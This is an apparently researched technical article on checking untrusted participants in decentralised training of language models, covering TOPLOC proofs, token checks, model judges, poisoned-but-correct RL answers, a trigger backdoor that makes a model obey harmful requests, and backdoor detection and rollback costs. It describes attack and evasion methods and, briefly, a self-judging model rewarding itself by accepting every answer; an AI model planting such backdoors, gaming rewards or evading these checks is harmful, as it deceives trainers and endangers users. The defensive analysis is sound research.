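In reinforcement learning, most participants can send text instead of gradients or activations. The model generates answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the computation, and the machines generating them do not need to exchange data with one another.

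In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used this division of labour to train a 32-billion-parameter model for the company Prime Intellect. Anyone could join as a worker and generate answers, even with consumer GPUs. A trusted cluster trained on the answers and sent the new weights back to the workers. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training. Workers had to download 62 GB of weights at a time, but they uploaded only text and a small amount of data about it.

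The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several answers to the same problem. Answer i gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose three of four answers are correct and earn 1, and the other earns 0. The correct answers each have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training then makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong one less likely. INTELLECT-2 used 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 answers per step.

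A worker might cheat to save computation by using a smaller model, stopping early or choosing easy problems. It might also write text that teaches the model something harmful. A program can quickly check the solution to a maths problem, but this check does not show where the text came from.

### How TOPLOC works

INTELLECT-2's main check is TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed to show that a worker ran the right model. It works as follows:

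1. While the worker generates an answer, it records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer for every 32 tokens.
2. It encodes their positions and values in a short proof and uploads this with the text.
3. A validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and finds the largest activations again.
4. The validator compares its values with those in the proof and accepts small differences.

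The encoding uses the fact that exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less passes through k points. For example, if the three largest activations are 9, 8 and 12, at positions 1, 2 and 4, the polynomial is x² − 4x + 12. The worker sends only the coefficients 1, −4 and 12. A validator that finds its own largest activations at the same positions evaluates the polynomial there and gets 9, 8 and 12. If the worker used another model, the validator's largest activations will probably be at other positions, where the polynomial gives unrelated values. The real version uses whole numbers that wrap around at a limit, which avoids rounding errors in the encoding.

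Each proof covers 32 tokens and takes 258 bytes. Storing all the last-layer activations for those tokens would take 262 KB for Llama 3.1-8B, the smallest model that Ong and colleagues tested. An answer of 10,000 tokens needs about 81 KB of proofs.

Ong and colleagues use the largest activations because rounding affects them least. A small activation may result from two large numbers almost cancelling out, and it can be zero on one GPU but not on another. Unlike BTARD and Verde, TOPLOC compares the numbers themselves instead of hashes, so honest workers can use different hardware.

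### Why checking is faster than writing

A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. An answer of 10,000 tokens requires 10,000 of these reads, although each read can serve several answers at once. The validator already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel in a single pass.

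Jaghouar and colleagues say that checking text can be up to 100 times as fast as generating it. At that speed, checking every answer would add about 1 per cent to the machine time spent on generation. Ong and colleagues measured 81 milliseconds for one validation with a 13-billion-parameter model. In the INTELLECT-2 run, creating the proofs reduced the workers' generation speed by about 1 per cent.

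### How reliable the proofs are

Computers store a number as a mantissa multiplied by two raised to an exponent, so 6.5 is 1.625 × 2². TOPLOC rejects a proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree. The table shows how many exponents differed in Ong and colleagues' tests, for the worst honest cases and the dishonest cases that came closest to passing.

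| Case | Differing exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Right model, different GPUs | at most 20 |
| Right model, different software for the attention layers | at most 28 |
| Limit | 38 |
| Right model with a hidden extra instruction | at least 67 |
| Wrong model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but the researchers set the limits after measuring the honest cases, so the lack of false alarms is not an independent result. The hardware tests also used answers of only 512 tokens. Rounding errors grow moderately as answers get longer, and in INTELLECT-2's main run the model was asked for answers of up to 10,000 tokens.

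Some kinds of cheating are harder to detect. TOPLOC could tell 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, but the difference between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was small. Ong and colleagues think TOPLOC may reliably tell those two apart only when the worker and validator use the same hardware and software. A worker might use 8-bit numbers to cut costs, since they save memory and computing. Jaghouar and colleagues are more confident that TOPLOC reliably detects models with reduced precision. TOPLOC may also miss slight changes to the weights or prompts.

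The proof also shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A worker could generate the text with a small model to save compute, then run it through the right model to create a valid proof. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this.

### The other checks in INTELLECT-2

Validators in the INTELLECT-2 run therefore made several more checks:

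- They calculated how likely the right model was to choose each token. In text that it wrote itself, most of these probabilities are close to 1. Text from a smaller model produces a second cluster close to 0.
- An answer had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. This prevented workers from saving computing by stopping early.
- Each worker's address, the step number and its number of submissions determined which problems it had to answer. Validators repeated the draw, so workers could not choose easy problems.
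- Rewards and other reported numbers had to be within fixed bounds, and files had to have the right format.

The bounds are a weak check, because a worker who reported a reward of 1 for a program that failed its tests would still be within the bounds. Workers ran the tests for programming problems on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues do not mention validators repeating them.

The trainer used only files that the validators had accepted. If the validators rejected a file, the worker was penalised and lost its place in the run. But they checked only a random part of the submitted data. If a worker submitted 20 false answers and the validators checked 10 per cent of its answers, it would have a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of escaping detection.

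Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how many workers they removed, so the run does not show how well the checks work against real attackers. The finished model was slightly better than the starting model. It scored 78.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, up from 76.6, and 67.8 per cent on a programming test, up from 66.1.

### How old answers hide the delay

Validation usually took less than a minute. The trainer did not have to wait for validation to finish, because it trained on answers from older versions of the model.

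In an experimental run with shorter answers, sending out new weights took an average of 14 minutes. Workers then needed about 22 minutes to produce enough answers that passed validation, so a full batch was ready 36 minutes after the new weights were. A training step took 22 minutes, so the trainer could complete about 1.6 steps in those 36 minutes, and the answers entered training about two steps late. Without validation, the batch would have been ready after about 35 minutes, which is still about 1.6 steps.

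Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested how training on old answers affects a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its rewards rose as quickly with a delay of four steps as with no delay. A validator in such a system can therefore take several minutes to check an answer and still stop a bad one before it affects the model.

### Poisoned answers that earn full reward

An answer can be correct and still teach the model something harmful. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies this in a system where participants share their answers and each trains its own copy of the model. The reward depends only on the final result and the format. Because GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, any unwanted content in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the solution.

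In most of the experiments, a quarter of the answers came from an attacker. The honest participants' models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, soon began producing the unwanted content. An irrelevant phrase appeared in nearly all their answers after about 40 rounds. The attack that spread a false sum had a success rate of about 90 per cent, and the one that spread calls to an outside code library had a rate of more than 50 per cent. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of the answers, which would make the finished model more expensive to use. The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters. Hiding the correct solutions from the participants did not stop the two attacks retested this way.

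Having several participants answer each problem gave some protection, because the attack failed if only a very small share of the answers to a problem contained the irrelevant phrase. When each participant wrote all the answers to its own problems, the false sum spread almost as well with fewer attackers.

TOPLOC alone would not stop this kind of attack, because a worker can run any text through the right model. INTELLECT-2's token probabilities might reveal a long passage that the model did not write, but a few odd words would barely change the overall pattern in an answer of several thousand tokens.

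### Checking each token

If all participants run the same model, they can check an answer token by token. In the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, honest participants always sampled from the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Participants ran each answer they received through their own copy of the model and looked for tokens outside the top 50.

This check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the outside code library. It did not stop the false sum, because the wrong number was often among the 50 most likely tokens. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a blog post on the same research, says the check caught about 20 per cent of the false sums. The check had no effect on the overlong answers, which the model had written itself.

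Checking an answer takes one pass through the model. Participants already have to make a similar pass to train on the answer, so the check could add very little computation.

A stricter check would repeat the random choice of each token. Blagoev and colleagues suggest publishing the random seeds and using RepOps, the library for exactly reproducible arithmetic, but did not build such a check. *DiFR* (2025) also repeats the choices with shared random numbers but tolerates small differences between machines. Its tests did not cover speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for a larger one to check.

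### Using another model as a judge

When participants run different models, an honest participant's answer may contain tokens that another participant's model would never generate. Blagoev and colleagues therefore tried a judge, a separate language model that checks each answer for mistakes and irrelevant or malicious content. If the judge rejects an answer, its reward becomes 0.

The main judge was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table compares it with three alternatives. The honest answers were solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

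| Judge | False sums accepted | Irrelevant phrases accepted | Honest answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, with reasoning | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14B, verdict only | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7B, with reasoning | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32B, with reasoning | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The main judge rejected most poisoned answers but also a quarter of the honest ones. If 25 of 100 answers contained the irrelevant phrase, it would reject about 24 of them and 19 honest answers, a precision of 56 per cent, which is too low to justify banning anyone. Rejecting honest answers could also slow learning, because a reward of 0 usually gives an answer a negative advantage, so training makes a good solution less likely. The larger judge accepted more honest answers but often failed to detect the irrelevant phrase, perhaps because it mainly assessed the mathematics.

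During training, the main judge stopped the irrelevant phrase completely. The false sum spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. The judge did not stop the overlong answers, for which Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task. They report in their paper that the judge also blocked the outside code library, but Gensyn says they did not manage to use the judge successfully on programming tasks.

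A judge also takes much more computing than a token check. This one had more than nine times as many parameters as the model being trained, and it wrote out its reasoning for every answer, so judging may have taken more computing than writing the answers. Judging would take a smaller share of the computing if the model being trained were larger. Blagoev and colleagues think a 14-billion-parameter judge is enough for models of any size, but they tested it on school mathematics, and harder problems might need a stronger judge. Using the model in training as its own judge worked poorly, because it could maximise its rewards by accepting every answer.

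None of the attackers in these tests tried to get past a defence. Blagoev and colleagues point out that an attacker could add text designed to manipulate the judge, and leave this for future research.

### Cheating on a live network

Covenant AI, which organised the Gauntlet runs, also built an open reinforcement learning network on Bittensor. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes how the network was used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. As in INTELLECT-2, participants generate the answers and a central trainer trains the model on them, but the proof is smaller, at 4 bytes for each token that the validator checks.

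To make the proof, a participant takes the 32 largest activations, sorts them into numbered size classes, multiplies each class number by a random number and adds up the results. For example, the classes 3, −2 and 5 with the multipliers 10, 4 and −7 give −13. If the validator puts the last activation in class 4 instead of 5, its sum is −6. The difference of 7 is well within the limit of 50, which rises for later tokens. The validator checks 16 tokens per answer, so guessing every sum is practically impossible.

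Participants found ways to cheat without forging any proofs. Some wrote answers with a smaller model and used the correct model only for the proof. Ong and colleagues had already described this weakness. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to give away the solution, and the model then stopped working through the problems.

Templar Research responded with a check on token probabilities. Validators look mainly at the 10th percentile, the value below which a tenth of an answer's token probabilities fall. They calculate it for the whole answer and again for the beginning, where the edits occurred. Because honest answers sometimes fail this check, validators ban a participant only if many of its sampled answers fail. A failed proof, however, leads to an immediate ban of about two hours. Validators also recalculate the rewards, so participants cannot claim that a wrong answer was right.

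Detection takes longer than in INTELLECT-2. Training runs in windows of about six minutes. The trainer uses new answers while the validators are still checking them, so bad answers can affect the model for one window before a ban. Templar Research says this did not destabilise training, but does not report detection rates or the number of bans.

### Developments in 2026

There appear to be no published 2026 tests of either TOPLOC or the judge against attackers in a large open run. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, did not provide one. It has 106 billion parameters and was released in November 2025, according to Sacra's *prime intellect*. Prime Intellect still trained it on slightly old answers, but inference.sh's *Intellect 3* says the training ran on a central cluster of 512 GPUs, where there were no outside workers to check.

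The future of Covenant AI's network is uncertain. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the company's founder announced in April 2026 that he was leaving Bittensor. Little research on poisoning has examined shared answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, cites the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues but studies only centralised training.

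Validators' delays could matter more as communication gets faster. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99 per cent of a model's 16-bit weights don't change at all in a typical step of reinforcement learning. Sending only the changed weights reduced the download for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB. The same reduction would shorten INTELLECT-2's 14-minute broadcast to less than ten seconds, so a one-minute check would take longer than the broadcast.

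## Backdoors and the cost of catching them late

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, and checks run during training rarely include the trigger. Removing the attacker later does not remove the backdoor, so the other participants may also have to undo part of the training.

### A backdoor planted from one stage

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* describes what its researchers believe is the first backdoor attack on pipeline training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model, on conversations about finance for 750 steps. They split the model into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second stage, where it could not read the model's input or output text. The attacker gradually altered its own layers so that the model would comply with harmful requests that ended in a particular word.

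The researchers then gave the model unsafe prompts and used Llama Guard 3 to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. Adding the trigger cut the share of safe answers from 80 per cent to 6 per cent. A model fine-tuned without an attacker also gave safe answers about 80 per cent of the time, so a safety test without the trigger would have shown nothing unusual. The loss on the finance conversations hardly changed either.

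The researchers put the fine-tuned model through 500 steps of safety training. It still complied with more than 60 per cent of unsafe prompts when the trigger was present. The same training undid a cruder version of the attack, which made the whole change at the start.

This is one experiment on one small model. The attacker also had to know which base model the run started from and which layers it held, though neither is hard to find out in an open run. A more important limit is that only one machine held each stage. In a run like Agora, several machines hold copies of each stage and average their weights. With eight copies, a plain average would shrink one attacker's change to an eighth of its size. The attacker could make larger changes to compensate, but these would be easier to notice.

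### Why ordinary checks can miss it

The researchers did not test any detector and left defences to future work, so the experiment does not show that the attack gets past any particular check. The argument that it would is based on how the checks work.

A check on the loss can miss a backdoor because it averages the loss over ordinary text. If one text in 100,000 contained the trigger, and the backdoor raised the loss on that text from 3 to 8, the average loss would rise by 0.00005. In Sentinel's tests, just changing the random seed moved the final loss by far more than that. LossScore can miss a backdoor for the same reason.

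A limit on update size is unlikely to help, because a gradual change never requires a large update. In a single pipeline, there may be no update to measure. Nobody else holds a copy of the attacker's stage, so its weights never have to leave the attacker's machine.

Monitoring average activations would probably not help much either. The later stages still predicted the finance conversations well, which suggests the altered stage's output on ordinary text stayed close to normal. A monitor might still detect a small jump each time the attacker changed the stage's weights. But Sentinel relies on an honest majority at each stage, and here the attacker was the only worker.

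Recomputation has a better chance of catching a backdoor. If a second machine repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting weights, it would end up with different weights from the attacker's, and comparing hashes, as in Verde, would identify the first altered step. This requires exactly reproducible arithmetic and at least twice the computing. But if the second machine only recomputed the activations from the attacker's current weights, it would find nothing wrong, because the activations are correct for those weights.

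### Planting a marker to expose a backdoor

Most detectors built specifically for backdoors come from federated learning, where the server can examine each client's model. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) has the server plant something like a backdoor of its own. Before sending out the global model, the server trains it to give chosen labels to images that look nothing like the clients' data. If a client then plants a backdoor that targets one of these labels, the client's training helps the model keep giving that label to the server's images.

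The server tests each returned model on the marker images, one label at a time. Suppose it has ten marker images for each label. If a client's model still recognises nine of the ten marked "truck" but only one or two for each other label, the server flags the client and identifies "truck" as the answer the backdoor produces. Clients can plant similar marks to check a server. Li and Dai report that the server's test consistently outperformed earlier defences.

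The weakness is in the unfamiliar images, which neural networks often assign to an arbitrary class with high confidence, as *Coward* (2025) points out. If an honest client's model classifies nearly everything unfamiliar as a truck, it will also give the expected label to the images marked "truck", and the server will wrongly accuse the client. Planting the marker makes this bias worse. *Coward* therefore proposes a detector that relies on backdoors colliding with one another instead of coexisting.

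Either way, the server has to train the marker into the model and then run every client's model on the test images, which takes more work than comparing updates directly.

### Checking the direction of updates

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, present AlignIns, a method that needs less computation. They argue that a client training for both the normal task and the backdoor moves its model in a slightly different direction from honest clients, even if its update is a normal size.

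AlignIns measures this in two ways. The server first computes the cosine similarity between each update and the current global model. It then takes the largest 30 per cent of the entries in each update and counts how many have the same sign as the majority of clients' updates. If a client's three largest entries have the signs +, + and +, and the majority signs are +, − and +, the agreement is 2/3. For each measure, the server calculates

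z = (x − median) / σ,

where x is the client's value and σ is the standard deviation across the clients. It rejects an update if z is above 1 or below −1 on either measure, so agreeing too closely with the majority is also suspicious. Finally, it shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length.

The main tests used 20 clients, four of them attackers, and three kinds of backdoor attack. The table shows how often the trigger made the finished model give the attacker's chosen label on CIFAR-10. The averages for uneven data are recalculated from the individual results because the paper's averages do not match them.

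| Defence | Trigger works, similar data | Trigger works, uneven data | Accuracy without an attack, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 60.2% | 85.1% |
| RFA | 75.5% | 54.1% | 79.8% |
| MultiKrum | 56.6% | 37.8% | 70.9% |
| FoolsGold | 42.6% | 35.8% | 86.0% |
| AlignIns | 2.2% | 1.9% | 83.8% |
| Attackers known in advance | 2.1% | 1.8% | 85.1% |

AlignIns removes bad updates before they enter the average, and it did almost as well as a server given the attackers' identities in advance. In a test with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round, the backdoor's trigger worked less than 2 per cent of the time. AlignIns added 0.13 seconds per round at the server, compared with 4.02 seconds for another filter.

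Xu and colleagues report how the finished models behaved but not the precision or recall of the filter. Its precision may be low. If honest values followed a normal distribution, each measure would reject 32 per cent of honest updates, and if the two measures were independent, together they would reject 53 per cent. In a round with 20 honest clients and no attack, the server would then discard about 11 updates. The filter reduced accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, but by about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 with uneven data. A server could not use such a filter to ban clients. Xu and colleagues also assume that clients send updates anonymously, so an attacker can try again in every round.

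In another test, detection alone failed to stop the attack. With uneven data and the simplest attack, the trigger worked 94 per cent of the time when the server checked only signs, 78 per cent when it checked only cosine similarity, and 47 per cent when it checked both. The figure fell to 1.7 per cent only when the server also shortened long updates, a step that limits their size but does not identify attackers.

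The thresholds also have to be set carefully. When the researchers relaxed both limits from 1 to 2 on the uneven data, the trigger worked 57 per cent of the time in the simplest attack and 81 per cent in one that keeps its updates small. Tightening the limit on cosine similarity to 0.5 did not help either, as the second attack then succeeded 64 per cent of the time. The server may have discarded so many honest updates that the remaining bad ones had more influence.

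Two attackers in the tests knew about AlignIns and copied signs from honest clients or from the majority. The trigger still worked only about 2 per cent of the time. Neither attacker tried to stay near the median on both measures at once, which would be a harder test.

Nearly all the tests used images. In the one text test, on the sentiment of tweets, AlignIns cut the trigger's success rate from 86 to 41 per cent. A defence that knew the attackers in advance did about as well, because the classifier often made the error the trigger was meant to cause even without an attack. AlignIns has apparently not been tried on a language model split into stages. It could in principle compare updates from machines that hold copies of the same stage, but a single pipeline has only one copy of each. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) proposes a detector for networks without a server, in which participants rely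 on their neighbours.

### How long a backdoor lasts

In the pipeline experiment, the attacker made its last change after about 250 of the 750 steps and then trained normally. At the end of fine-tuning, the model complied with 94 per cent of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger. It still complied with more than 60 per cent after the safety training, about 1,000 steps after the last malicious change. Removing the attacker at step 250 would therefore probably have made little difference to the finished model.

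In the slowest test by Dolatabadi and colleagues, Sentinel took an average of 230 steps to ban workers. A detector that slow would have banned this attacker at about the time the attack finished.

The safety training was gentle, with a learning rate one tenth of that used in fine-tuning. Stronger training might have removed more of the backdoor, but could also have damaged what the model had learned about finance. The organisers could train against the trigger directly if they knew it, but usually they would not.

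Other backdoors fade quickly. The harmless backdoor that Qin and colleagues used to check a server disappeared soon after clients stopped reinforcing it. How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend on whether honest training affects the same behaviour, which it rarely did in Lycklama and colleagues' attacks on rare pictures. Neurotoxin, one of the attacks in the AlignIns tests, tries to make its backdoor last by avoiding the parameters that honest clients change most.

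Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a clean set of participants may not be enough. Honest clients compute their updates from the current model, so if that model is already poisoned, their updates differ from those they would have computed from a clean one, even if the filter removes every later attack. The proof puts an upper limit on this difference but does not show that it disappears.

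### What a rollback costs

The most direct repair is to ban the attacker, return to a checkpoint saved before the attack, and repeat the training from there. Suppose the run saves a checkpoint every C steps and the detector has a latency of L steps. If an attack is equally likely to start at any point between two checkpoints, it starts C/2 steps after the last clean one on average. The average number of steps to discard is then

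L + C/2.

With a checkpoint every 500 steps and a latency of 230 steps, the average loss is 230 + 250 = 480 steps of training. The loss ranges from 230 steps, if the attack starts just after a checkpoint, to about 730, if it starts just before the next one.

The table gives the average for other combinations. The shortest latency, 6.5 steps, is about what Sentinel needed for most attacks on activations.

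| Detection latency | Checkpoint every 100 steps | Every 500 steps | Every 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 steps | 57 | 257 | 1,007 |
| 230 steps | 280 | 480 | 1,230 |
| 2,000 steps | 2,050 | 2,250 | 3,000 |

Each step of detection latency adds one step of lost training, and each extra step between checkpoints adds half a step. With a fast detector, most of the loss comes from the gap between checkpoints, so saving more often helps a great deal. But with a latency of 2,000 steps, saving every 100 steps instead of every 500 reduces the loss by only 9 per cent.

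These figures assume that the organisers know when the attack began. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) notes that a server usually does not know this, so it may be unable to choose a clean checkpoint. In the example, the latest checkpoint is corrupted 46 per cent of the time (230/500) because the run saved it after the attack began. The organisers could always go back to the second-latest checkpoint, but that would discard 750 steps on average and would be safe only if no attack went undetected for more than 500 steps.

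They also have to keep enough old checkpoints. If they save one every 500 steps and keep only the latest three, a clean one is certain to remain only if they detect the attack within 1,000 steps of its start.

A loss of 480 steps is less than half a per cent of a 100,000-step run, but 64 per cent of the 750-step run in the backdoor experiment. Starting such a short run again would be a sensible repair, because it would take 750 steps at most and the 500 steps of safety training did not remove the backdoor. Repeating 480 rounds of the Covenant-72B run would have taken about a week.

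Several attackers can multiply the wasted work. If nine of them attack one after another, each waiting until training has recovered from the previous attack, nine rollbacks discard 4,320 steps on average. Someone who only wants to waste computing could therefore benefit from being caught late. Wrongful accusations also waste computing, because the organisers then discard good work. When an attack only raises the loss, organisers can often avoid a rollback and let training recover, as it did in the BTARD tests. With a backdoor, though, a normal loss does not show that the model has recovered.

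### Repairing the model from stored updates

If the attack may have started at any time, the safest repair is to remove the detected attackers and retrain from the beginning. Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover to reduce the work this requires of phones and other small devices. During the original run, the server stores every global model and every client's update. After removing the attackers, it starts a new model and estimates the update each remaining client would have sent, instead of having the client train again.

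The estimate adapts FLDetector's formula, using the difference between the old and new global models. Cao and colleagues found that sharing one Hessian across all clients, as FLDetector does, could leave the recovered model little better than random guessing, so FedRecover calculates a separate one for each client.

Because errors in its estimates accumulate, the server asks clients for real updates in the first rounds, at regular intervals, in the last rounds, and whenever an estimate looks unusually large. In a test on handwritten digits, FedRecover reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted by 40 attackers from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, with an error rate of 7 per cent on normal digits. Full retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover saved an average of 88 per cent of the clients' computation and communication.

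In return, the server has to store a great deal of data. For 100 clients and a model with 1.2 million parameters, 1,000 rounds of updates take up 480 GB at four bytes per parameter. For Covenant-72B, the selected updates would take up about 15 million GB at two bytes per parameter, although compression would reduce this. The server also has to see individual updates, so FedRecover does not work with ordinary secure aggregation. Its theoretical guarantee requires a loss function with a simple bowl shape, which neural networks do not have.

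FedRecover also depends on a detector for its list of attackers. Cao and colleagues report that it matched full retraining even when the list contained mistakes. But retraining with the same list would also include any attackers the detector missed, so a match does not by itself show that FedRecover removed their influence.

### Backdoors that nobody detects

A backdoor that is never detected triggers no rollback, so it adds nothing to the number of discarded steps. That number is therefore a misleading measure of a detector. Suppose ten attackers each plant a backdoor at a different time, with the same latency and checkpoints as in the example above. On average, a detector that catches all ten causes 4,800 steps to be discarded, while one that catches five causes only 2,400 to be discarded but leaves five backdoors in the model.

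If someone finds a backdoor after the run, the loss is much larger. If the attack began at a random time in a run of 100,000 steps, the organisers would have to repeat 50,000 steps on average, provided they knew when it began and still had a checkpoint from before then. Otherwise, they would have to repeat the whole run. People may also have copied the model by then, and repairing the original would not repair their copies.
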